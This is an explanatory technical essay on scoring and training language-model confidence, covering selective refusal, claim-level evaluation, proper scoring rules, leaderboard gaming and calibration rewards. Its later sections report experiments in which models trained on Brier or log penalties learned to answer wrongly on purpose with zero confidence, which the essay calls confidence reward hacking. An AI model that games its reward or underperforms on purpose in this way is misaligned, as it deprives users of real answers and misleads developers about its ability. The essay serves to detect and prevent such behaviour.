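Leaving out refusals and scoring only the answers is the simplest method, but it can favor a model that refuses hard questions. On SimpleQA, 43% of GPT-5-mini's answers were right, against 21% of o4-mini's. GPT-5-mini answered only 37% of the test, so the two percentages cover different questions and don't show that it is twice as reliable. A weather service would gain the same kind of advantage by publishing forecasts only on days that are easy to forecast. A model could even get a perfect score by answering only one question it was sure of.

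An evaluator can avoid this by making the model guess after each refusal. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use such a two-stage test. The model first answers or says "I don't know", and if it refuses, a second prompt asks for its best guess. The guesses show whether the model refused the right questions. Two figures summarise this: the share of errors that the model withheld, and the share of right answers that it gave without being forced. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects:

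| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

Instructing models to say "I don't know" gives the lowest error rate among answered questions, but it also removes more than half of the right answers. With this instruction, Llama-3-8B refused 99.8% of the questions.

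The I-CALM prompt tells the model to state its confidence, lists five principles about truthfulness and responsibility, and offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for a refusal. Under this scoring, the model should answer when its confidence is above 70%. With GPT-5 mini, the prompt worked slightly less well than a simple cut-off for choosing which answers to withhold, but the confidence stated under the prompt had a better Brier score across all the questions (0.186 against 0.218).

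Zong and colleagues combine the last two columns of the table by adding them and subtracting 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed an equivalent formula in 1884 for Finley's tornado forecasts. Refusing everything, answering everything and refusing at random all score about 0, so a model can't gain by changing only how often it refuses. The confidence cut-off scores 0.48 and the "I don't know" instruction scores 0.35. Averaged over three models, the I-CALM prompt scored 28.7% higher than the best method that answered the same number of questions.

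A model forced to guess after refusing may do worse than if it had answered at first, which would make its refusals look better targeted than they were. The evaluator can test for this by running the same questions with an instruction to always guess. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini refused 63.2% of the questions without this instruction, and adding it raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. The model would therefore have answered roughly 9% of the refused questions correctly, compared with 43% of the questions it did answer.

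A risk-coverage curve shows a model's error rate at every level of caution. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and plots the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. Model B has an error rate of 15% when it answers half the questions and 40% when it answers all of them. Model A's confidence never varies, so its expected error rate is 40% however many questions it answers. The best point on the curve for a user is where the next answer's chance of being right falls to that user's threshold.

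*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* summarises a version of this curve by averaging accuracy over all levels of coverage. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average was 0.533 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.041 for Llama 4 Maverick. Part of that gap comes from how many questions each model can answer, so the average has the same problem as a Brier score without a baseline. The curve also depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it can't show whether a user could find the right cut-off from the stated percentages.

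For most purposes, it makes sense to collect a guess and a confidence for every question, including those a model refused. The Brier score and its three terms then cover the same questions for every model. Evaluators can also report the share of questions each model did not refuse and its error rate on them, because these figures describe what users will see.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

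A biography of a scientist may contain dozens of claims, some of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that an answer with at least one false statement could count as an error, but add that it would be natural to consider how many errors it has. Evaluators usually count errors by splitting the answer into claims, such as "she was born in 1931", and grading each one, which makes each claim a forecast with its own correctness event.

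In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of assigning confidence to parts of an answer. Five models wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also split all the answers, including its own, into about 25 claims each and graded the claims against Wikipedia.

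Scores for a long answer depend on whether it is split into claims or sentences. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were right but only 46% of the sentences, because a sentence with several claims counts as wrong if any of them is wrong. Changing how answers are split therefore changes the base rate and the uncertainty term. It can also change the AUROC, which at best was 0.80 for claims and 0.68 for sentences in those biographies.

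In the method that worked best overall, the model wrote ten more answers to the same prompt, and a small language model estimated how strongly each one supported the claim. The method's AUROC was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and question set. But the confidence scores were better for ranking claims than as probabilities, since most methods rarely had an ECE below 0.1.

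Ranking claims by confidence is enough to decide which ones to delete. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less confident half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removes 23 of the 28 errors and 27 of the 72 correct claims. Under the stated-penalty rule, the deletion improves the score if the penalty for a false claim is more than 27/23, or about 1.2, times the credit for a true one. This corresponds to a threshold of about 54%.

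A model can also learn to state a confidence for each claim itself. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained two small models to write a list of claims with a probability for each, and then to write the answer from the claims above a cut-off. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The uncertainty term and the skill in this table are calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores:

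| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | UNC | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training, biographies | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.04 |
| Llama after training, biographies | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 | 0.268 | 0.225 | −0.19 |
| Llama after training, FactBench | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 | 0.195 | 0.132 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B after training, FactBench | 80.4% | 0.143 | 0.661 | 0.205 | 0.158 | −0.30 |

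Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC than on the Brier score, because a model can do well on the Brier score by always predicting its average accuracy. But on these tests the trained models had worse Brier scores than that constant prediction. The AUROC shows that their confidence carries some information, and recalibration would probably make the skill positive. Without recalibration, a reader who took the percentages next to each claim literally would be worse off than one who knew only the average accuracy.

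### Claims that are wrong together

Claims in the same answer are rarely independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may get the birthplace, the degree and the employer wrong at once. Meteorologists have a similar problem with neighbouring rain gauges, which often record the same storm.

This affects the margin of error. Suppose a test has 500 biographies with 25 claims each, and the correlation between the correctness of two claims in the same biography is 0.2. The formula for repeated attempts at a question gives

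12,500 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) ≈ 2,155

so the 12,500 claims carry about as much information about accuracy as 2,155 independent ones. For the bootstrap, the evaluator should draw whole answers rather than single claims. If several biographies are about the same person, they should stay together as well.

Dependence between claims also makes it hard to estimate the chance that a whole answer is correct. If each of 25 claims has a 95% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. If they are always right or wrong together, it is 95%. The confidence figures for the individual claims are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to score the whole answer should ask the model for a separate probability that it contains no errors.

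Bouchard and colleagues tested several ways of combining claim scores to predict what share of an answer's claims are correct. A plain average worked best overall. Using the lowest score in the answer reduced the correlation with the true share by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The test is fair for that purpose, but the lowest score may still be useful to someone for whom a single false claim is serious.

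Splitting an answer into claims can also produce claims that depend on each other. "Born in Lyon" and "born in France" may count as two claims, though the second follows from the first. A long answer full of such overlaps would dominate the average. Giving every answer the same total weight, however many claims it contains, limits this effect.

### Facts the answer leaves out

A model can raise its share of correct claims by writing less or by adding easy claims. Scoring only the claims it makes ignores the facts it omits, just as scoring only the questions it answers ignores refusals. To measure omissions, the evaluator needs a list of facts that a good answer should contain.

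Liu and Wang used a benchmark with such lists, FactRBench, to measure recall, the share of the listed facts that an answer includes. Raising the confidence cut-off made the remaining claims more accurate but lowered recall. A larger penalty per claim during training had a similar effect because it made the model write fewer claims. The trained model still had a better combination of accuracy and recall than the original at the settings they compared, so its higher accuracy didn't come only from writing fewer claims.

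In Finley's table, a false claim would be a false alarm and an omitted fact would be a miss. The 2,680 correct negatives have no equivalent, because nobody can count the false statements that a biography doesn't make. Meteorologists sometimes handle such cases with the threat score, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. If an answer includes 12 of 20 listed facts and makes 3 false claims, its threat score is 12/(12 + 8 + 3) = 0.52. The score weights omissions and false claims equally, so an evaluator who cares more about one of them should report the two counts separately.

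The threat score doesn't use confidence, and an omission has no stated probability to score. The evaluator can get one by asking a separate question about each omitted fact, such as "In what year did she receive her doctorate?", and requesting a confidence with the answer. This works like the forced guess after a refusal. If the model gives the right year with high confidence, it left out a fact it could have stated correctly, perhaps to keep the answer short. A wrong year with low confidence suggests that the omission was sensible.

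## Check whether a score can be raised without better knowledge

The Brier score is strictly proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit Winkler and Murphy with apparently coining the term "proper" in 1968. But honest reporting is sure to be the best strategy only if forecasters can't influence which events count and care only about the expected score. Evaluations of language models often break these conditions. For example, a developer may leave out hard questions or aim for first place on a leaderboard instead of a good average. The published score can then improve without any improvement in the model's knowledge.

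### What a proper score still allows

Wilson notes that forecasters can reduce the risk of a bad score on a single forecast by reporting a less confident probability than they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 90%. Reporting 90% gives an expected Brier score of 0.09, but the score is 0.81 if it stays dry. Reporting 70% worsens the expected score to 0.13 but limits the worst case to 0.49. Forecasters have little reason to do this in a test with hundreds of questions, because one bad miss hardly changes the average.

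A forecaster can also improve a proper score by learning the base rate. If a model is right 80% of the time, switching from always saying 50% to always saying 80% improves the score from 0.25 to 0.16, though neither forecast separates right answers from wrong ones. Meteorologists call a score equitable if all such constant forecasts have the same expected score. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) proves that no score that averages over separate forecasts can be both proper and equitable. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes each answer has an 80% chance of being right must expect to do best by saying 80%, so other constants have to score worse.

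They consider propriety more important, and suggest comparing a forecast's score with the best score an unskilled forecast could get. For the Brier score, that is UNC, the score from always forecasting the base rate.

### Simulate the incentive

An evaluator can test a scoring formula before using it. They choose a plausible set of confidence values, assume that each is the true chance of a right answer, and simulate the outcomes several thousand times. They then score the honest values and some distorted versions, such as values pushed towards 0% and 100% or replaced by their average. If a distorted version scores better on average, the formula rewards hedging, which here means reporting confidence values other than the honest ones.

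ECE does badly on this check. Suppose there are 200 answers in ten groups of 20, and q(1 − q), the variance of a single outcome, averages 0.2. Honest, perfectly calibrated confidence values will have an ECE of about 0.08 from chance alone. Using the average accuracy as the confidence for every answer lowers it to about 0.025, because chance errors average out better in one group of 200 than in ten groups of 20. On a small test, a forecaster can therefore get a better ECE by discarding useful information. The loss shows up in RES, which is zero for any constant forecast, and in the Brier score, which gets worse.

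### Skill scores that reward exaggeration

Dividing by a reference forecast's score can destroy propriety. Suppose an evaluator scores each question separately as

1 − (p − y)²/(c − y)²

where c, the reference forecast, is 0.8. The divisor is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so an error on a right answer counts 16 times as much as an equal error on a wrong one. If a forecaster believes the chance is q, the report with the best expected score is

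p = qc² / [qc² + (1 − q)(1 − c)²]

| Belief | Best report | Expected score if honest | Expected score with best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | −2.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 94% | −2.32 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 98% | 0 | 0.69 |

A forecaster who thinks an answer is probably wrong does best by saying 80%. One who agrees with the reference also gains by exaggerating.

The evaluator can fix this by dividing every squared error by the same number. If earlier questions gave a base rate of 80%, that number can be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, whatever the outcome. The skill score is then a rescaled Brier score, so reporting honest probabilities is again the best strategy. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that taking the base rate from the test itself makes the skill score improper, except in very large samples.

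The usual Brier skill score divides the forecaster's average Brier score by the reference's average. This greatly weakens the incentive to misreport a belief, because a single outcome hardly changes the reference's average. Suppose the reference always says 80%, and the other answers in the test each have an 80% chance of being right. A forecaster who believes one answer has a 50% chance of being right does best by reporting about 63% if the test has ten questions, and 51% if it has 100.

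Murphy found the same pattern in 1973. Calculating skill forecast by forecast could encourage a lot of hedging. Calculating it for a whole collection of forecasts encouraged only a little, and the score was approximately strictly proper for collections of about 100 or more. Mason later claimed that the Brier skill score is proper, but Gneiting and Raftery reject the claim, as do Jolliffe and Stephenson. The dispute has little practical importance for a test of 1,000 questions, but it matters more if an evaluator calculates skill separately for many small topics and averages the results.

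Subtracting the model's score from the reference's score avoids the problem even in a small test, because the reference's score doesn't depend on what the model reports. The "Brier skill score" in *FutureSim* doesn't divide by a reference, so it also avoids the problem, and the paper proves that this score is strictly proper.

Robert Winkler proposed a proper skill score in 1994 that does divide by something related to the reference:

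[(c − y)² − (p − y)²] / T

T is (1 − c)² if the forecast p is at or above c, and c² if it is below. The divisor therefore depends on the forecast but not on the outcome. For a forecaster who believes q, the expected score is [(q − c)² − (p − q)²]/T. Honesty makes this positive unless q equals c, and any forecast on the other side of c makes it negative, so switching sides to get a smaller divisor never pays. (Lai and colleagues print a different divisor, which would make the score improper and is presumably a misprint.)

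Winkler tested this score on rain forecasts for 20 US cities from 1966 to 1983. The ordinary skill score correlated at 0.76 with how often it rained in a city, compared with 0.44 for the new score. Lai and colleagues found a similar difference in six cities, but the margins of error were much wider in cities where rain was rare. An evaluator would probably also get wide margins of error for a model that is almost always right.

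### Padding and selection

Suppose Model B, which was right 60% of the time in the earlier examples, gives 500 answers with a Brier score of 0.19. An evaluator then adds 500 trivial questions, and the model gets them all right with 90% confidence. Each of these answers has a squared error of 0.01, so the overall Brier score falls to 0.10. The original 500 answers are no better than before, but skill against the model's own accuracy rises from 0.21 to 0.375 because pooled skill increases when a model separates easy questions from hard ones.

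A model can also improve its score by skipping hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that forecasters who want a low average Brier score should skip some questions even if they know the exact probabilities. An honest forecast of q has an expected score of q(1 − q), so it is expected to improve the average only if q(1 − q) is below the current average. A model with an average of 0.19 would improve its expected average by refusing whenever its confidence was between about 26% and 74%. At an average of 0.09, that range would widen to between 10% and 90%, and any forecast between 30% and 70% would make the average worse whether or not the event happened.

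To detect padding or selection, an evaluator can rescore the models on the questions they have in common, and separately on the questions that other models found hard. Gneiting and Raftery state that scores are directly comparable only if they cover the same set of cases. Fixing the question list in advance prevents padding, and requiring a confidence for every question prevents selective refusal. If a model still gives no confidence after being forced to guess, the evaluator can enter 50%. The penalty is then always 0.25, the largest average penalty an honest forecast can receive, so a calibrated model never gains by withholding its confidence.

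Even with a fixed list of questions, a model can improve its Brier score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence, so accuracy has to appear next to the Brier score.

Some forecasting websites score people relative to the crowd. If a site adds up these relative scores, forecasters no longer benefit from skipping questions, but they do benefit from copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen show that the crowd's average forecast scores at least as well as the average member of the crowd, so someone who knows nothing about a question gains by repeating that forecast. One of them, a highly ranked forecaster on Metaculus, estimates that a new user who always copied the crowd's median could reach the top 100 within a few months. A forecaster could also make bad forecasts from extra accounts to raise their main account's relative score.

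An AI leaderboard that compared each model with the average entrant would have the same weakness, because a developer could enter several poor models to lower the average and raise a good one's score. Scoring against a fixed reference removes this advantage.

### Leaderboards and prizes

Suppose you and a rival are competing for a prize for the lowest total squared error. One question is left, and you are behind by 0.15. You believe the chance of "yes" is 55% and expect your rival to say 55%. If you say 55% too, you are certain to lose. If you say 100% and the answer is "yes", your rival's error is 0.2025 and yours is 0, so you win. Exaggerating raises your expected error on the question from 0.2475 to 0.45, but also raises your chance of winning from zero to 55%.

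MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the opposite temptation for someone in the lead. In 2010, MacKay was ahead near the end of the first football prediction tournament run by the mathematics department at York. To protect the lead, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities for the last few games. These turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

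A bonus for reaching a certain Brier score has the same effect as a prize for coming first. In both cases the reward isn't proportional to the score, so maximising one doesn't maximise the other. MacKay recommends making bonuses proportional to the score and having everyone submit all their forecasts in advance. Submitting in advance stops people from reacting to the standings, but they still have an incentive to take risks if only a few top places win money. Sempere and Lawsen make this criticism of Metaculus tournaments.

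A language model's developer may test many versions and publish only the best result. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and their Brier scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best score will be about 0.019 better than that version's expected score. Overconfident versions may also have more variable scores, which gives them a better chance of coming first. Testing the winning version on new questions shows how much of its lead was luck. Organisers can limit the problem by allowing each developer one entry, chosen in advance, and by publishing scores with margins of error instead of ranks alone.

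### Using the answers to improve the score

Foster and Hart point out that anyone can recalibrate forecasts in retrospect. A developer could bring a model's REL to zero by recalibrating its forecasts against the test's own answers.

Recalibrating a model's confidence on the test questions is legitimate if the evaluator calls the result a recalibrated score, but it doesn't show how the model would do on new questions. In the earlier example of a 200-question test, chance alone gave a perfectly calibrated model an average REL of 0.01, so recalibration would appear to improve its Brier score by that much but would make it about 0.01 worse on new questions. In the extreme case, a probe gives every answer a different value. Each group then contains one answer, so its observed accuracy is either 0 or 1, and recalibration produces a perfect Brier score however bad the probe is.

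To check whether a correction improves the score only by fitting the test, the evaluator can fit it on half of the questions and score it on the other half. If the improvement mostly disappears, it came from fitting the test. A developer who wants credit for recalibration should fit the correction on separate questions and finalize it before the test.

Leaked answers are harder to detect because they look like better knowledge. If 200 of 1,000 answers leaked into Model B's training data and it answers those 200 questions correctly with full confidence, its accuracy rises from 60% to 68% and its Brier score improves from 0.19 to 0.152. The model does know those 200 facts, but the score overstates how well it knows similar facts. Splitting the score into REL and RES doesn't reveal the leak. The best check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score drops.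 Keeping the test private, as ConfidenceBench does, reduces the risk of leaks.

### A score that is deliberately not proper

Some researchers doubt that a proper score is the right goal. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, argues that a factual question has one settled answer, so it makes no sense to reward a model for stating how often each option is correct. Burns would rather reward models for admitting ignorance than for making confident mistakes. The distributional correctness score (DCS) uses the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers and to an added "I don't know" option:

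DCS = (C − W)(1 − K)

C is the probability assigned to the correct answer, W is the total assigned to the wrong answers, and K is the probability assigned to "I don't know". The score runs from −1 to 1, and complete refusal scores 0.

The case for this score is clearest when two models both assign 40% probability to the correct answer. One assigns 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other assigns 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know", and scores 0.12. They have the same accuracy, because the correct answer is the most likely choice for both. The difference could matter to a user, since the first model is much more likely to say something false.

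But the argument about settled facts is weak, because evaluators can check the calibration of such probabilities in the usual way.

Burns states that DCS is "intentionally not a proper scoring rule", and the incentives are easy to work out. Suppose a model's best answer has a chance q of being right. Whatever it puts on "I don't know", it does best by giving all the remaining probability to that answer, for an expected score of

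(1 − K)²(2q − 1)

The best choice is K = 0 if q is above 50% and K = 1 if it is below. A model that is 51% sure should therefore report 100%. If a model is 70% sure of one answer and puts the other 30% on a single wrong answer, reporting those probabilities honestly has an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 100% has an expected score of 0.40. Training a model to maximise DCS would leave it with two responses, complete certainty and complete refusal. A stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers leads to the same policy, and users would learn nothing more from the confidence figures. Burns allows different weights for right and wrong answers, which move the 50% threshold but leave the incentive to exaggerate.

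Burns tested six models, the largest with eight billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, all six scored below zero, so a model that refused every question would have beaten them. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. Some models had slightly positive scores on benchmarks where their accuracy was 0%. Burns takes this as a sign that DCS can detect knowledge in a model that misunderstands the answer format. These scores also mean a small positive score doesn't show that the model ever prefers the right answer.

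DCS requires a list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities for them, so it doesn't suit open questions or many commercial models. It can show how a model divides its probability between errors and refusal, but it is a poor target for training or competition.

### An audit list

These checks apply to a published score as well as to a planned test:

- Fixed questions: the evaluator chose the list and the weight of each question before seeing any results, and every model's score covers the whole list. Some of the questions are new or private.
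- Mandatory confidence: every question has an answer and a confidence, including a forced guess after each refusal. The evaluator set the value for missing confidences in advance and reports how many there were.
- Independent reference: the base rate used for skill comes from other questions, and its value appears next to the skill score. The evaluator also gives the plain difference between the model's score and the reference's.
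- Separate data for adjustments: nobody used the test answers to recalibrate the model, choose a prompt or pick the best version. If several versions took the test, the evaluator reports all their scores.
- Scoring code: in simulations where the stated probabilities are true, no distorted set of probabilities beats the honest one. Always giving the base rate scores zero skill, apart from chance.
- Results shown together: accuracy, coverage (the share of questions the model answers without being forced), REL and RES.

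## Use a proper score as a training reward

The incentives a score creates matter more in training than in testing, because training changes the model to raise its score. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program calculates a reward for each response, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. For questions with checkable answers, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores confidence, so a lucky guess stated with 100% confidence gets the same reward as an answer the model gets right consistently. A proper score takes confidence into account, but using it as the only reward trains the model to answer wrongly.

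### Why the Brier score fails on its own

A language model can get a perfect Brier score by answering wrongly on purpose, for example with "Unknown", and stating 0% confidence. If it instead tries to answer correctly and states its true chance p of being right, its expected penalty is p(1 − p). This is above zero unless the model is certain, so even a model with a 90% chance of being right scores better by answering wrongly on purpose.

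In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that correctly answered 63% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect zero.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, got the same result with a three-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics questions and two versions of HotpotQA. They also tried the log score, another proper score, whose penalty is −ln of the probability given to what happened. With either score as the only reward, accuracy never exceeded 0.03%.

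### Adding a reward for right answers

The obvious repair is to give the model 1 point for a right answer and subtract k times the Brier penalty. If the model states its true chance p of being right, it expects

p − kp(1 − p)

A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns 0, whatever k is. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt:

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty only | k = 1 | k = 2 |
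|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

At k = 1 the formula simplifies to p², so trying always raises the expected reward, and a better answer always raises it more. Averaging stated penalties over all thresholds with the Brier weights gives the same reward. At k = 2, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12 if it tries, so it does better by failing on purpose. In general, failing on purpose gives a higher expected reward whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is 50% at k = 2 and 75% at k = 4.

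The reward can also penalize effort directly. At k = 2, if a model raises its chance of answering a hard question correctly from 10% to 20%, its expected reward falls from −0.08 to −0.12.

Damani and colleagues prove that with k = 1, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state an honest confidence.

Their proof covers other proper scores too. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, S(p, 1) the penalty for stating p when the answer is right, and S(p, 0) the penalty for stating p when it is wrong. Then trying harder never lowers the expected reward if

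S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

The left side is the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence. It is largest at low confidence, where a right answer is a surprise. For the Brier score it equals 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 for right answers is enough to offset it. For the log score, the penalty at 1% confidence is 4.61 for a right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one, and the difference grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed reward for right answers can always offset it.

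One experiment tested the log score on a toy task in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next draw. The model could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with a reward of 1 minus the log penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier penalty, it kept making valid predictions and got 34.4% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

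On HotpotQA, however, accuracy was only slightly lower with the log penalty (59.5%) than with the Brier version (62.1%). A model that has an incentive to fail on purpose won't necessarily learn to do so during training.

### What the combined reward achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and one of the two from another third, so that the model would meet questions it couldn't answer reliably. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. These are the results on 1,000 test questions with all the evidence in place, with UNC and skill calculated from the published figures:

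| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | UNC | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.233 | −0.59 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.233 | 0.06 |
| Correctness reward, then Brier penalty on the confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.236 | −0.02 |
| Combined reward, k = 1 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.235 | 0.11 |

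The model with the correctness reward was nearly certain of every answer, so its Brier score is close to its error rate. The combined reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy differed by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

A constant confidence would have produced most of the gain in skill, since replacing every confidence of the correctness-trained model with 63% would have raised its skill from −0.59 to 0. Only the remaining 0.11 is evidence that the combined reward taught the model to separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to beat its base rate.

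The third row shows another way to prevent deliberate errors. The Brier penalty could change only the text after the answer, so the model was like a weather forecaster, who can change the forecast but not the weather. The model remained accurate, but its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that the correctness-trained model may have been a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

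Asking the correctness-trained model to write out an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

The positive skill didn't carry over to other models. With the combined reward, OLMo-2-7B had a skill of about −0.01 on HotpotQA and Qwen3-8B about −0.19. Both were much better calibrated than with the correctness reward, but their AUROC was only 0.58.

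### When the penalty is too large

Tan and colleagues looked for deliberate errors by splitting accuracy by difficulty. They call the behaviour confidence reward hacking. These are results for Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained separately on each set:

| Reward | HotpotQA with missing evidence: easy | Medium | Hard | Ordinary HotpotQA | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
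| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 66% | 39% | 32% |
| Brier penalty, k = 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% | 65% | 38% | 31% |
| Brier penalty, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% | 65% | 0% | 32% |
| Log penalty, full weight | 20% | 6% | 2% | 65% | 0% | 27% |

At k = 1, accuracy is close to that of the correctness reward on every dataset. At k = 2 on HotpotQA with missing evidence, the model loses about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This roughly matches the formula, under which failing on purpose raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy falls to zero with the same reward. The log penalty reduces accuracy more on most of the datasets, which also fits the formula, because deliberate errors raise the expected reward under that penalty up to a 65% chance of being right.

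The results on the hard BigMath questions fit this explanation less well, because k = 2 did no visible harm even though the model got only 32% of them right. That average may combine questions the model nearly always gets right with questions it almost never gets right. Failing on purpose would lose a lot of reward on the first kind and gain very little on the second. Tan and colleagues don't determine when the behaviour appears.

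They warn that a developer could easily miss when a model gives up on hard questions, because its overall accuracy may still rise during training if it improves on the rest. Comparing the model with a correctness-trained version at each level of difficulty would reveal the problem.

### Conditions for a reward that resists this

Tan and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer can depend on confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model with a chance p of being right expects pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c). For honesty to be best, this has to peak at c = p, so its slope there must be zero:

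pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0

More confidence must also never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one. These requirements make the reward proper, but they don't rule out deliberate errors. To rule those out, Tan and colleagues add the condition f(0) ≥ g(0), which means that at zero confidence a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

This one comparison is enough. If the model always states its true chance c, its expected reward has slope f(c) − g(c). That difference never shrinks as c rises, so if it isn't negative at zero, it isn't negative anywhere. For the Brier penalty with weight k, the difference at zero is 1 − k, so the largest safe weight is k = 1.

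Even an unbounded penalty can be safe if the bonus varies with confidence. For example, under the score that weights every threshold equally, an answer at confidence c earns c if right and c + ln(1 − c) if wrong, and both are 0 at zero confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging stated penalties over thresholds always gives a reward that meets their conditions, provided the weights are continuous, never negative and have a finite total below any given confidence.

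The shape of the reward still matters because it determines which mistakes are penalized most. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. With the Brier penalty at k = 1, stating 50% and stating 90% both lower the expected reward by 0.04. With equal weights, stating 50% lowers it by 0.05 and stating 90% lowers it by 0.13, so a model whose estimate of its chance is uncertain should err on the low side. Across three small models, the rewards that penalized overconfidence more tended to produce less of it, except in one model that often broke the required answer format.

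But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training. On DeepMath, the equal-weight reward gave 33%, 23% and 29% accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions, while the correctness reward gave 53%, 39% and 42%.

These rewards also discourage refusals, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while an attempt with even a 1% chance of being right has a positive expected reward. A developer who wants refusals can reward them separately. At k = 1, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p², so a reward of 0.25 for "I don't know" makes refusing the better choice when p is below 50%.

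Tan and colleagues propose subtracting a constant from each of f and g instead, but this doesn't work as intended. With the Brier reward and a threshold of 50%, an honest attempt with probability p of being right gets an average reward of (p − 0.5)². A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.25, the same as a right answer given with certainty. A model with a 90% chance of being right would therefore get more reward by answering wrong on purpose (0.25) than by trying (0.16).

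### Why training may miss the best policy

The theorems compare honest attempts with deliberate errors, but models usually start training overconfident. If a model is right 45% of the time and always states 95% confidence, its average reward at k = 1 is about −0.05. Giving up would earn 0, and giving the same answers with 45% confidence would earn 0.20. The model therefore has to learn to lower its confidence before it learns to give up. This apparently happened in these experiments, since accuracy at k = 1 stayed high.

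Training also barely changes how often a model states confidence values that it almost never uses. Wang and colleagues calculate that if a model states one value in 98% of similar cases, the total training signal on its choice of confidence is at most 0.04, on a scale where the rewards themselves can differ by 1. The signal is weak even when the value the model usually states is badly wrong. This may be why Qwen3-8B gained so little in the experiment by Damani and colleagues.

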